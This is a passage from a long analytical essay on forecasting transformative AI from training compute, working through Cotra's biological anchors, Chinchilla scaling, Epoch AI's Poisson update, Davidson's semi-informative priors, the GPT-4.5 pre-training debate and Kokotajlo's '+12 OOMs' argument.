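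In 2020, Kaplan and other researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on more parameters and less on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind later found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, which is known as the Chinchilla result after a model DeepMind trained in 2022. Developers who followed Kaplan's advice had built models that were too large and trained them on too little data. Later researchers traced the difference between the two findings partly to the small size of Kaplan's models and to parameters he had left out of his count.

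The Chinchilla result raises the compute requirement for a model of a fixed size. In Cotra's formula, the number of data points grows as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, and the Chinchilla result changes that exponent to 1. Her video-game player has 3e9 parameters and her brain-scale model has 3e14, which is 100,000 times as many. The brain-scale model therefore needs 100,000 times as much data as the video-game player, up from 10,000 times with the old exponent. If both exponents give the same data requirement for the video-game player, the compute requirement for the brain-scale model rises tenfold.

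A developer can reach the same performance with less compute by training a smaller model on more data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this cut the requirement by a factor of about 3.7 at the compute levels of 2023, and that the reduction stays below 10x over much of the range developers use today.

The choice between the two depends on whether transformative AI has to be as large as a brain. A brain can learn only from one lifetime's experience, so natural selection may have made it larger than an engineer with plentiful data would. If so, a smaller model could match it. But larger networks tend to learn more from each new example, and Cotra thought a transformative model would need to learn quickly.

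Either effect is about an order of magnitude or less, which is small compared with the disagreement about the yearly rate. A forecaster who uses a measured rate covering 2022 has probably already counted some of the saving and should not subtract it again.

### An error about growth and an error about the threshold

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in February 2026 that Cotra was wrong about growth in effective compute, not about the threshold. He relied on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who had checked Tom Davidson's later model of AI progress against Epoch AI's data. Davidson's model extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them.

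Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x a year, from 3.6x more physical compute and 3.0x better algorithms. Their estimates for spending and the price of computation were close, but they expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. According to Alexander, Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox enters the measured rates.

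The 3.6x for expected growth may be a mistake, since the same number appears as the measured growth of physical compute. Cotra's assumptions about spending, prices and algorithms after 2025 multiply to about 2.5x a year, and Crox also gives 2.5x for Davidson's model. If so, the error about growth was even larger than Alexander says.

Crox also lowered the compute needed to automate the whole economy from 1e36 FLOP to 2e32, because he judged that the models of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Correcting growth alone moved the forecast date from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the requirement alone moved it to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028, with an average of 2030 across his scenarios. About half of the revision therefore comes from his new judgement about the requirement, and faster growth is not evidence for that judgement.

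Alexander's conclusion holds up better for Cotra's own forecast, because her distribution is centred lower than Davidson's. Her medium-horizon median is 3e34 FLOP. At her rates, effective compute was 2e27 FLOP in 2025 and grows tenfold every two and a half years, so it would reach that threshold in about 2043, or later once spending levels off. If algorithms improve 3x a year instead, effective compute was 1e29 FLOP in 2025 and, growing 10.7x a year in total, would reach the same threshold in 2030. This earlier date requires spending and algorithmic efficiency to keep growing at those rates for five more years.

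Faster growth in effective compute also slightly raises the estimated requirement, which partly offsets the earlier dates that faster growth implies. If effective compute has reached 1e29 instead of 2e27 without producing transformative AI, that result rules out more of the low thresholds, and the median requirement rises. The effect on dates is small because Cotra put little probability on those thresholds.

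### Why training compute no longer ranks models

The conversion assumes that, of two models from the same year, the one trained with more compute is better. That was a good rule for OpenAI's models until 2025. Earlier GPT releases were each about a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP for pre-training. Instead, it probably used less training compute in total than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Epoch AI considers this very likely in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), though the exact amounts are uncertain. OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model.

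Much of that post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeded. This teaches models to work through a problem at length before answering. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg estimate that the gain on some benchmarks is equivalent to using roughly ten times the training compute. They had few models to compare, however, and could not always be sure that two models differed only in their reasoning training.

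The gain from reasoning training took little compute at first because developers started from a low base. OpenAI increased the compute for this training about tenfold between o1 and o3, its first two generations of reasoning models. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can reasoning models scale?* that increases of that size every few months would soon bring reasoning training up to the total compute available. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about 4x a year.

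Reasoning models also use more computation to answer each question, which training compute does not include. In OpenAI's launch charts for o1, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to about 80% as the computation used to answer increased a hundredfold, with no further training. The same trained model can therefore look weak or strong depending on how much computation it uses to answer. A forecaster who treats its failure as evidence about a threshold has to decide how much computation makes a fair test. Cotra's definition does not settle this because it counts only training.

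Progress sped up at about the same time. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a regularly updated version of Ho and colleagues' ability score, on a different scale. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, as developers turned to reasoning and reinforcement learning. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra highest, at 166. If a 2026 model used no more than Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, six years of algorithmic gains would put it at 4e29 on Cotra's scale if the gains were 3x a year, or 2e31 if they were 6x.

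Another way to place a model on the scale is to start from its ability and work back to compute. Ho and colleagues score GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. With their average value of k, closing that gap by compute alone would take a training run about 28 times as large as GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-4 scores 1.60, so matching GPT-5 with GPT-4's methods would take roughly 500 times GPT-4's compute, or 1e28 FLOP. Converting from 2023 to 2020 algorithms at 3x a year raises that to about 3e29 FLOP. The multiple of 500 ranges from about 200 to 6,000, depending on which Llama family is used to estimate k.

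Estimating a model's effective compute from its performance works even when the developer keeps its training compute secret, but this method can't be used to test a threshold. If a company trains a much larger model and it performs worse than expected, the method assigns it a low effective compute, so the result doesn't count against any threshold above that figure. To learn from such a failure, a forecaster needs an estimate of effective compute that doesn't depend on the model's performance.

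## How strongly a disappointing model counts against low thresholds

After placing a model on the compute scale, a forecaster estimates how likely its failure would have been under each possible threshold. Truncation sets this probability to zero for every threshold the model has passed. That is too low, because a developer can use enough compute and still not get transformative AI.

A model trained with enough compute for transformative AI may still disappoint because of poor data or methods, such as the ones developers used before the Chinchilla result. Deployment also takes time, and people often discover what a model can do only after its release. Users of GPT-3 took a long time to find that it did better at arithmetic problems if they asked it to work step by step. There are also few attempts to learn from, since only a handful of companies can pay for the largest training runs and each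 run tests one design.

Invented figures can show how much these reasons matter. Suppose a model has just passed the threshold. There is an 80% chance that its developer used good enough data and methods, a 70% chance that somebody then finds the important abilities within a year, and a 50% chance that their use spreads fast enough for the effects to be visible by then. The chance of all three is only 28%, so a forecaster who checks after a year has a 72% chance of seeing a failure even though the model passed the threshold. Under Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the probability of that threshold by 0.72 before rescaling. If the model had a thousand times more compute than it needed, the three chances might be 99%, 95% and 90%, and the chance of seeing a failure would be only about 15%.

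The likelihood of a failure therefore rises gradually with the threshold, from close to zero for thresholds far below the model's compute to close to one for thresholds far above it. Choosing how fast it rises in between is the hard part.

### Epoch AI's Poisson update

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model used a gradual likelihood of this kind. It treated the arrival of transformative AI as a Poisson process, the standard model for random events such as radioactive decays, with an average yearly rate that depends on the compute of the largest training run. If the expected number of arrivals over some period is m, the chance of seeing none is e^(-m).

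The yearly rate grows as compute to the power of 0.3, so a tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles it. The scale T is the amount of compute at which one would expect transformative AI to arrive in one year, and the forecaster's threshold distribution supplies the probabilities for T. Epoch AI describes the update in words. The plainest reading of them gives

$$P(\text{no TAI so far} \mid T) = \exp\left(-\sum_i y_i \left(\frac{C_i}{T}\right)^{0.3}\right)$$

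where each period i has lasted y years with a largest run of C FLOP. T is softer than the threshold in truncation. A year with runs of exactly T FLOP has a 63% chance of producing transformative AI. At a tenth of T the chance is 39%, and at ten times T it is 86%.

The evidence Epoch AI fed in was 8 years at 1e17 FLOP, 2 years at 1e23 and 1 year at 1e25. For T = 1e25, the expected number of arrivals is

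$$8 \times (10^{-8})^{0.3} + 2 \times (10^{-2})^{0.3} + 1 \times 1^{0.3} = 0.03 + 0.50 + 1 = 1.53$$

and the chance of having seen nothing is e to the power of −1.53, or 22%. The eight early years contribute almost nothing. The next table repeats the calculation for other scales and, for comparison, other exponents.

| Scale T (FLOP) | Expected arrivals (exponent 0.3) | Chance of none (exponent 0.3) | Chance of none (exponent 0.1) | Chance of none (exponent 1) |
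|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e23 | 6.1 | 0.2% | 0.4% | Almost 0 |
| 1e25 | 1.53 | 22% | 3% | 36% |
| 1e27 | 0.39 | 68% | 11% | 99% |
| 1e30 | 0.05 | 95% | 33% | Almost 100% |

These figures depend slightly on what "expect" means. If it means even odds of arrival within the year, instead of one arrival a year on average, the 22% becomes 35%.

Truncating Barnett's bell curve, which is centered around 1e32 FLOP, at 1e25 removes about 1% of its probability and leaves the median unchanged. The Poisson update is more gradual but makes the larger revision, removing about 6% and raising the median to 10^32.2 FLOP. It keeps about a tenth of the probability below 1e25, but it also takes some away from 1e26, 1e27 and 1e28, which truncation leaves untouched.

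A disappointing run can count against thresholds above its own compute because the model gives runs below the threshold T some chance of success. If 1e27 FLOP were enough to expect transformative AI within a year, a year at 1e25 FLOP would have had about a one-in-five chance of producing it. Whether that is reasonable depends on what determines the compute requirement. A lucky design might well cut the compute needed by a factor of ten. A cut by a factor of a million is harder to believe, but the model still gives runs that far below T a 1.6% chance of success per year.

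The exponent affects how far the update shifts the distribution as well as how smooth the update is, although Epoch AI fixed it at 0.3 on the grounds that it "merely determines the smoothing of the update". With an exponent of 1, the update is close to truncation, and scales of 1e27 or more lose almost no weight. With an exponent of 0.1, a scale of 1e30 loses two-thirds of its weight relative to extremely high scales, so the same failures would push the distribution much further up. A forecaster therefore needs a reason for choosing 0.3, and the three training periods don't provide one.

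The list of training periods is also rough. If its eleven years end in 2023, the first eight run from 2013 to 2020, and AlphaStar had used about 1e23 FLOP by 2019. If compute had instead risen evenly from 1e17 to 1e23 over those eight years, the chance of having seen nothing at T = 1e25 would fall from 22% to 13%. But earlier runs should count for less than their raw compute, which partly offsets this error, because Epoch AI measures the requirement in FLOP with 2023 algorithms and those runs used worse ones.

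A more serious weakness is that the formula treats each year as an independent attempt. Developers copy one another's methods, so they often make the same mistakes in data or training. If there is a 20% chance that the whole field shares some flaw that would have prevented success at any of these levels, the likelihood can't fall below 20% for any threshold. The 0.2% at T = 1e23 becomes about 20%, a hundred times higher. Cotra's definition limits this objection because it allows only two to five years for design work. If the missing ingredient would take twenty years to find, the threshold was higher all along. But a shared flaw that researchers could fix in three years is compatible with a low threshold under her definition, and the Poisson update doesn't account for it.

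### The correction for an upper bound

Epoch AI's model also includes an adjustment that lowers the compute requirement. The justification for this adjustment is how the Direct Approach estimates the requirement, not the failure of any model.

The method estimates how much compute it would take to train a language model whose scientific writing a human judge can't tell from a scientist's. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a 2024 explanation of the method, gives the example of a judge trying to tell a chess program from a grandmaster by looking at their moves. Most games last fewer than 100 moves, so if the judge needs 250 to be confident, the program plays as well as a grandmaster for practical purposes. Epoch AI measured scientific papers in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Its 80% interval for the number of tokens a judge should need to read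 was 2,000 to 222,000, and a typical paper is about 5,600 tokens long. It then assumed that human judges are slower than a perfect reasoner, by a median factor of about 53, which makes the model's task easier.

The Chinchilla scaling law converts this number of tokens into an amount of compute. It divides a model's prediction error into a part that no model can remove and a part that shrinks as parameters and data grow. The second part reveals that a model wrote the text, so it must fall tenfold for a reader to need ten times as many tokens to detect the model. With the law's central values, that takes about 900 times more parameters and 3,700 times more data, or about 3 million times more compute. This steep increase in compute explains much of the width of Epoch AI's distribution.

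A model that could imitate scientists this well would probably be transformative, but a model may not have to imitate them to be transformative. It might do science in some more efficient way, or transform the economy without doing science at all. Epoch AI therefore regards the result as a soft upper bound, unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude above the true requirement if the models remain of the present kind. To turn the bound into an estimate, it shrinks every distance from 1e25 FLOP to five-sevenths of its original length:

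$$\log_{10} T_{\text{new}} = 25 + \tfrac{5}{7}\,(\log_{10} T - 25)$$

A requirement of 1e32 becomes 1e30, and one of 1e39 becomes 1e35.

On Barnett's curve, the Poisson update raises the median from 10^32.0 to 10^32.2, and the rescaling then lowers it to 10^30.1. (Reversing the order gives 10^30.2.) The judgement about the upper bound therefore moves the estimate down by about two orders of magnitude, ten times as far as all the failures up to 2023 move it up. Barnett's curve is only an example, since he may already have allowed for both adjustments. Still, anyone who attributes the difference between Epoch AI's first and last distributions to the absence of transformative AI would get the direction of the update wrong.

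The factor of five-sevenths is a judgement, and it lowers high requirements far more than low ones. A requirement a little above 1e25 hardly changes, while one at 1e39 falls by a factor of 10,000. If the bound is too high because models can do science without imitating scientists, it isn't obvious why the error should grow with distance from the largest training run of 2023.

### Growth in compute as a series of failed trials

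Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving treats failure more abstractly. It forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person for no more money. Davidson's method gives the probability of AGI that someone should assign if they had been in isolation since 1956 and had heard only how much time, labour and compute had gone into AI, and that nobody had built AGI.

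Laplace's rule is a poor guide for that person, because it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of the field and 91% within ten years. Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability based on how often ambitious research projects succeed. If this is 1/N, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is

$$\frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Here v is the number of "virtual successes", which sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) uses a first-trial probability of 1/100 as an example. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

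Under this rule, a failure changes a small first-trial probability less than a large one, because someone who always expected a long search learns little from a short one. With years as trials, Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300 falls only to 1/364 after 64 years without AGI. He concluded that the record of failure was not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. Anyone who put that chance below about 5% would have to have believed before the research began that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

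Failures count for more when each 1% increase in the largest training run is a trial. For example, if the first trial has a made-up 1/1,000 chance of success and v is 1, the chance that the next tenfold increase succeeds falls from 19% at 1e17 FLOP to 7.5% at 1e25 FLOP, after about 1,850 failed trials. If v is 0.5, it falls below 5%.

Despite that larger update, Davidson's forecast was highest when he measured trials in compute, because he expected compute to grow so fast that many more trials would take place before 2036. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years as trials, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute. He also considered starting the count around 2000, when a computer as powerful as the brain was becoming affordable. Starting then would exclude most of the earlier failures and raise the forecast further. His overall estimate was 8%.

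Davidson's trials are all equally good, whereas in Epoch AI's Poisson process a larger run is a better attempt, so for any given T the yearly rate of success keeps growing with run size even as failures accumulate. The two also treat time differently. If the largest run stays the same size for a year, Davidson's compute version contains no new trials and the estimate doesn't change. Epoch AI counts that year as evidence, and a second year at 1e25 FLOP would cut the likelihood of T = 1e25 by another 63%. Epoch AI's treatment of time seems better, because it allows for the time developers need to find better data and users need to discover what a model can do.

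A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* rejected the whole approach. He thought that a "first trial" at AGI was not clearly defined and could not have a sensible probability, let alone one that affected every later trial. Davidson partly answers this. He chose the first-trial probability to match a judgement about a longer period, such as a 10% chance of success within 20 years, and with that judgement fixed, it makes little difference whether a trial lasts a month or a year. He also argued that the method does not need trials, since it amounts to a probability distribution over the total effort needed.

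The assumption of a constant chance is harder to defend, and Davidson called it unrealistic. In a variant of his model, AGI requires several independent achievements, and the chance of success starts very low, climbs for decades and then slowly declines. That is closer to how a forecaster with a threshold distribution thinks. But the only evidence the variant uses is that AGI doesn't exist yet. It leaves out evidence about how close AI has come. Davidson listed this as a weakness and thought it made his forecasts for the next few years too high.

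### GPT-4.5 and the dispute over pre-training

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was larger than GPT-4, and OpenAI made it mainly by scaling up pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Many users found it only slightly better than the cheaper models they already had.

Some people who follow AI forecasting assumed, without trying to prove it, that pre-training had stalled, and argued that this should have moved forecasts later. Pre-training had beaten expectations for years, and forecasters had moved their dates earlier each time. If the gains were now running out, they argued, forecasters should reverse part of that shift, but few seemed to be doing so.

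The argument rests on the theorem that a forecaster's probability before seeing a result must equal the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If good news would raise the probability, bad news has to lower it. The argument also treated the two changes as equal in size, which the theorem does not require. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to transformative AI by some date and is 80% sure that the next large model will impress. If an impressive model would raise the 40% to 45%, a disappointing one has to lower it to 20%, since 0.8 × 45% plus 0.2 × 20% is 40%. Anyone who confidently expected pre-training to keep working should therefore have changed their estimate more after bad news than after good news.

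Others replied that the result was less surprising because GPT-4.5 wasn't much larger than earlier models. OpenAI has not published its training compute, but a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the kind of cluster available in 2024, performs about 1e20 FLOP per second. Running it for three months at 40% of that speed would give about 3e26 FLOP. That would be fifteen times GPT-4's compute, whereas GPT-4 used nearly seventy times GPT-3's. The newer models that people compared with GPT-4.5 may themselves have used about four times as much compute as the original GPT-4, in which case GPT-4.5 used only three or four times as much as they did. By similar estimates, clusters planned for 2028 to 2030 would allow between 1,700 and 3,500 times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 was therefore an early and rather small test, about a third of the way from GPT-4 to that scale in orders of magnitude.

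GPT-4.5 also lacked the reasoning training that smaller models were starting to get. Computers that could cheaply run such a large model through long chains of reasoning were only just becoming available, so users first saw a version that was less capable than its pre-training could support.

Another reply was that pre-training only has to produce a model good enough for reinforcement learning to turn it into one that can automate AI research, so a plateau above that level would hardly delay anything. This is a fair point, but it makes the forecast depend more on reinforcement learning, which can be unstable and had a much shorter track record. Forecasters whose confidence came from the long, smooth trend in pre-training therefore had less evidence once they relied on this argument.

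Ho and colleagues' ability scores allow a rough check. On their scale, ten times the compute adds 0.39 points on average, so fifteen times should add 0.46 (or between about 0.33 and 0.54, depending on which family of Llama models is used to estimate the rate). GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a gain of 0.49. If OpenAI's methods had not improved since GPT-4, the extra compute raised the score about as much as usual.

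But OpenAI had almost two years to improve its methods. At the frontier's average rate of 0.30 points a year, GPT-4.5 should have scored about 2.6. Perhaps the compute helped less than usual and better methods made up the difference. Or perhaps most of the field's progress in methods during that period came from reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 did not have. We can't distinguish between these explanations using one model's score, and the estimate of its compute may also be off.

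GPT-5 scored 2.65 that August, probably with less training compute than GPT-4.5, and the best models improved faster after 2024 than before. A forecaster who had expected progress to slow after GPT-4.5 would have been wrong. Developers had another way to improve their models, and forecasters who argued for later dates had relied too heavily on one source of progress. The faster improvement does not show that pre-training was still working well.

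### A missed threshold and falling returns

The argument about GPT-4.5 combined two observations. A model trained with about 3e26 FLOP was not transformative, and it may have improved less than expected for its size. A forecaster should treat these separately because they are evidence about different quantities.

The Poisson formula covers the first kind of failure. A year at 3e26 FLOP without transformative AI has a likelihood of 50% if the requirement T is 1e27 FLOP, 92% if it is 1e30 and 98% if it is 1e32. The odds of 1e32 against 1e30 rise by only 7%, so people who already expected a high requirement should hardly have changed their estimates. (Converting the run to 2023 algorithms would make the update somewhat larger.) The formula doesn't take the model's reception into account, so the likelihoods would have been the same if GPT-4.5 had delighted everyone without transforming the economy.

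Evidence that each further order of magnitude of compute adds less ability can raise high estimates of the requirement as well as low ones. A forecaster might have extended a trend in ability to estimate the requirement at 1e30 FLOP, three and a half orders of magnitude above GPT-4.5. If each order of magnitude beyond GPT-4.5 adds only half as much ability as expected, the remaining distance doubles to seven orders, and the requirement rises to about 3e33 FLOP. This revision is far larger than the model's failure alone would justify.

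A claim that the trend has weakened needs better evidence than users' complaints. In Ho and colleagues' equation, ability grows with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same modest gain. Users who pay ten times more for a small improvement may reasonably complain about diminishing returns even when the model is exactly on trend. To show that the trend has weakened, a researcher would have to train models of different sizes with the same data and methods and find that the largest do worse than the smaller ones' results would suggest.

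In Epoch AI's Direct Approach, such a finding would change the exponents of the scaling law but not the Poisson update. Epoch AI gave each exponent a standard deviation of 0.05. If both exponents were 0.05 lower, making a reader need ten times as much text to tell a model's writing from a human's would take about 60 million times more compute, instead of 3 million times.

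## Where the removed probability should go

Truncating a single curve multiplies all the remaining probabilities by the same factor. But Cotra's distribution is a weighted mixture of anchors, so a forecaster updating it has to decide whether to change the weights as well as the curves.

### Cutting a mixture

Suppose a forecaster assigns 20% probability to a low hypothesis, which puts the threshold between 1e24 and 1e28 FLOP, with each order of magnitude equally likely. The other 80% goes to hypotheses with higher thresholds. A company then trains a model with 1e26 FLOP, and it is not transformative. This result rules out the lower half of the low hypothesis's range.

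That result had a 50% chance if the low hypothesis is true and was certain otherwise. Bayes' rule therefore cuts the low hypothesis from 20 points to 10, and 10 out of the remaining 90 is 11%. In general, if hypothesis i has weight w and a share m of its probability lies below the cut, its new weight is

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i\,(1 - m_i)}{\sum_j w_j\,(1 - m_j)}$$

The forecaster also rescales each hypothesis's remaining probability to sum to one. Doing both gives exactly the same result as adding the curves first and then truncating the total.

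A forecaster who rescales each curve but forgets to update the weights leaves the low hypothesis at 20%. All ten percentage points removed from below 1e26 then move to the range between 1e26 and 1e28, which doubles from 10% to 20%, while the probability of higher thresholds stays the same. This error grows each time a larger model is built and fails to be transformative.

| Largest model without TAI (FLOP) | Weights updated: low hypothesis | Weights updated: chance at next tenfold | Weights fixed: low hypothesis | Weights fixed: chance at next tenfold |
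|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 1e25 | 16% | 5.3% | 20% | 6.7% |
| 1e26 | 11% | 5.6% | 20% | 10% |
| 1e27 | 6% | 5.9% | 20% | 20% |

If the weights on the hypotheses stay fixed, the forecaster's probability that the next order of magnitude of compute will be enough for transformative AI quadruples after three have fallen short. If a fourth also falls short, the low hypothesis has no probability left to rescale, and the method no longer works. Fixed weights are right only if the forecaster had already taken the failures into account when choosing them.

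### How Cotra set her weights

Cotra adjusted the anchors' weights by judgement. She wrote that any anchor that had given probability to the excluded levels should count as less credible, but she gave no formula and didn't report the weights she used before excluding those levels, so nobody can check whether her final figures follow from Bayes' rule.

Cotra also describes the evidence a little inconsistently. The lifetime anchor's 30% loss multiplies its odds relative to an untouched anchor by 0.7, a factor of 1.4 against it, but when she assigned the anchor 5%, she called the same evidence "almost a factor of ~2". The difference matters little, because working backwards from 5%, she would have started at about 7% with a factor of 1.4 and about 9% with a factor of two. She also gave a separate reason for a low weight, which is that models need far more experience than people.

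Some readers came to think she had given the lifetime anchor too little probability. In a 2022 discussion of Flamingo, a DeepMind model that takes images and text, one commenter wrote that the lifetime anchor now seemed more likely and that they would make the advance update against it smaller. Another reader found 5% puzzlingly low even before any new evidence. Spreading 85% evenly over the 17 orders of magnitude between 1e24 and the evolution anchor's 1e41 gives 5% to each, and about 25% to the region around the lifetime anchor.

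These complaints differ in size. Undoing the whole factor of two would only return the anchor to about 9%. Raising it from 5% to 25% requires multiplying its odds by more than six, from 1:19 to 1:3. Most of that increase has to come from a different starting weight or a different view of how much experience a model needs, rather than from the market argument.

Cotra made no cut at the high end of the distribution. Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who was investigating AI timelines for the Center on Long-Term Risk, questioned this difference in treatment. Cotra replied that the evidence against low thresholds affects only some orders of magnitude, so it makes sense to remove those from each anchor. She saw no specific reason to remove a few orders of magnitude from the far right of the distribution, and instead gave the long-horizon and evolution anchors less weight because they fitted the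 overall evidence less well.

She also told him how to express other views in her model. Someone who thinks a scaled-up GPT would be transformative should put most of the weight on the short-horizon anchor, and could narrow its horizons to between 0.1 and 30 subjective seconds. Someone who thinks a model with 1e15 parameters could be transformative after 30 subjective years of training, which she found pretty unlikely but not crazy, should put more weight on the lifetime anchor.

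Her answer about the high end is reasonable as long as the doubts are about an anchor's assumptions. For example, the long-horizon anchor assumes that researchers will find no shortcut for teaching long-horizon skills, and anyone who doubts that should doubt the whole anchor. But an argument that some particular amount of compute is enough would, like the market argument, count against only part of an anchor's distribution. If 1e35 FLOP were enough, lowering the weights of the two highest anchors would still leave too much probability above 1e35, because the medium-horizon anchor has a median of 3e34 and so puts a good deal of its probability there.

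### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo (2021) made an argument of this kind in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. He imagines that all computers become a trillion times faster in 2016, so that DeepMind trains something with 1e35 FLOP instead of training AlphaStar with 1e23, and asks how likely it is that transformative AI appears by the end of 2020. He meant this as a vivid way of asking whether the threshold, with 2020 algorithms, is 1e35 FLOP or less.

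Cotra's distribution implies an answer of about 50%. Kokotajlo answered 90%, and said that he would have answered 99% if he had made no allowance for unknown unknowns and the opinions of others. He based this on five projects that researchers could try with such a budget:

- OmegaStar is AlphaStar with ten million times as many parameters, which makes it about the size of a human brain. Learning 30,000 video games would use about 1e34 FLOP, and the rest would go on predicting text, images and video.
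- Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model of 1e17 parameters. Copies of the model split up tasks and check one another's work, and 50,000 such organisations compete over 50,000 generations.
- Crystal Nights repeats evolution in a virtual world, with the researchers breeding for intelligence. It would have to be a million times more efficient than natural evolution.
- Skunkworks automates engineering. It breeds designs over many generations and tests them in extremely detailed simulations.
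- Neuromorph simulates brains neuron by neuron. A simulated year of one brain costs about 1e25 FLOP, which leaves room for 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

Kokotajlo thought that each of these would probably produce something transformative within five years. If each had an independent 50% chance, all five would fail only 3% of the time, but the chances are not independent. In a later comment, Kokotajlo gave perhaps a 20% chance that language models stop improving predictably with scale before compute grows by six more orders of magnitude. He thought this would probably make Amp(GPT-7) fail, and perhaps OmegaStar too.

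Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, criticized Neuromorph in the comments below *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Simulating a day of its life for 100 generations of 100 worms would take about 3e17 FLOP, which cost about $3, yet as far as he knew nobody had produced a working simulated worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because a worm's genes can specify each neuron individually, whereas human genes must rely on general rules. Shah answered that even if this made the simulation a hundred times more expensive, it would cost only $300, and Kokotajlo agreed that a factor of a hundred was not much.

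The budget for Amp(GPT-7) has a larger problem. A commenter noted that Kokotajlo had counted six FLOP per parameter where running a trained model takes two, which lowers the compute needed. But Kokotajlo also assumed that each call to the model processes a single token. If a call used 500 tokens, a few paragraphs of text, the evolutionary stage alone would take about 2.5e37 FLOP, or 250 times the whole budget. Researchers could run fewer generations, but they would need to know how many are enough.

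This was the main complaint in a review of the post. The reviewer liked the question of what else could be built with a given amount of compute. Forecasters usually imagine a technology and ask how much compute it needs, but they should also ask this question, since there may be an easier way to get the same result. But the reviewer thought the five projects were chosen to sound big. Scaled down to GPT-3's actual budget, Amp could still run for 1,600 generations, which also sounds like a lot, and the post doesn't connect either 1,600 or 50,000 generations to what the system could do.

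Kokotajlo acknowledged that he had mostly described how to train the systems and left readers to judge the results. He had hoped for objections to specific designs, and considered the question about 1e35 FLOP the post's main contribution. I think it was, but the 90% still rests mostly on intuition.

### Whether low thresholds gain in proportion

Suppose a forecaster who started with Cotra's distribution comes to believe that 1e35 FLOP has an 80% chance of being enough, rather than 50%. Thirty percentage points of probability must then move from above 1e35 to below it. Kokotajlo calculated in a footnote that spreading them in proportion to the probability already there would multiply everything below 1e35 by 1.6. The 30th percentile would become the 48th, and the median date would move from a little after 2050 to a little after 2040.

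He called the resulting curve obviously silly, because the probability drops sharply at 1e35. A smoother curve would start falling earlier and put the median date earlier still. Commenters instead objected that the proportional spread might give the low thresholds too much of the removed probability.

Kokotajlo's argument has three premises: the threshold is a single unknown number, the five projects are evidence that it is below 1e35, and they are not evidence about where below 1e35 it lies, because they show that twelve orders of magnitude are probably enough but not that six are too few. These premises imply that the probability of each lower threshold should grow by the same factor.

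He compared this to guessing how much steel a bridge will need. Someone who knows little about bridges might guess anything from 100 tons to a billion, then learn that the world's longest bridge took 450,000. It would be odd to move all the probability they had placed above 450,000 tons to just below it. If they initially thought every factor of ten was equally likely, their probability that the bridge needs less than 1,000 tons should rise from 14% to 27%.

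The main critic started from a different premise, that a forecaster's probability for low thresholds may depend on something specific, such as whether a new approach works. If the five projects provide no evidence about that approach, accepting them should not change the chance that it works. The probability removed from above 1e35 must then go to the middle of the range.

Both arguments are valid, and an example shows how they differ. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% probability to thresholds within five orders of magnitude of AlphaStar (up to 1e28 FLOP), 50% to those between 1e28 and 1e35, and 30% to higher ones. If the forecaster learns only that the threshold is below 1e35, the 30% falls to zero and the 20% rises to 20/70, or about 29%.

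Now suppose there are two independent routes to transformative AI. A new idea has a 20% chance of working, and would need less than 1e28 FLOP. Scaling up present methods has a 62.5% chance of working by 1e35 FLOP, but no chance of working by 1e28. The threshold is whichever requirement is lower. This gives the same 20%, 50% and 30% as before.

| | Scaling works by 1e35 | Scaling does not work by 1e35 |
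|---|---|---|
| New idea works | 12.5% (threshold below 1e28) | 7.5% (threshold below 1e28) |
| New idea does not work | 50% (threshold from 1e28 to 1e35) | 30% (threshold above 1e35) |

If the forecaster learns that scaling works by 1e35, the whole right-hand column disappears, including 7.5 of the 20 points below 1e28. The 12.5 points left below 1e28 are still 20% of the remaining 62.5, and the probability of a threshold between 1e28 and 1e35 rises from 50% to 80%. Both versions follow Bayes' rule, but "scaling works by 1e35" is a stronger statement than "the threshold is below 1e35" because it also excludes some of the cases in which the threshold was low.

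Kokotajlo accepted this reasoning in a similar example the critic gave with coins, but doubted that it applied to the actual evidence. He argued that present methods might need only one or three more orders of magnitude of compute, so evidence that they scale should also raise the probability of low thresholds. The critic answered that most, perhaps 80%, of their own probability for thresholds within four orders of magnitude came from unforeseen combinations of techniques, and the rest from straightforward scaling.

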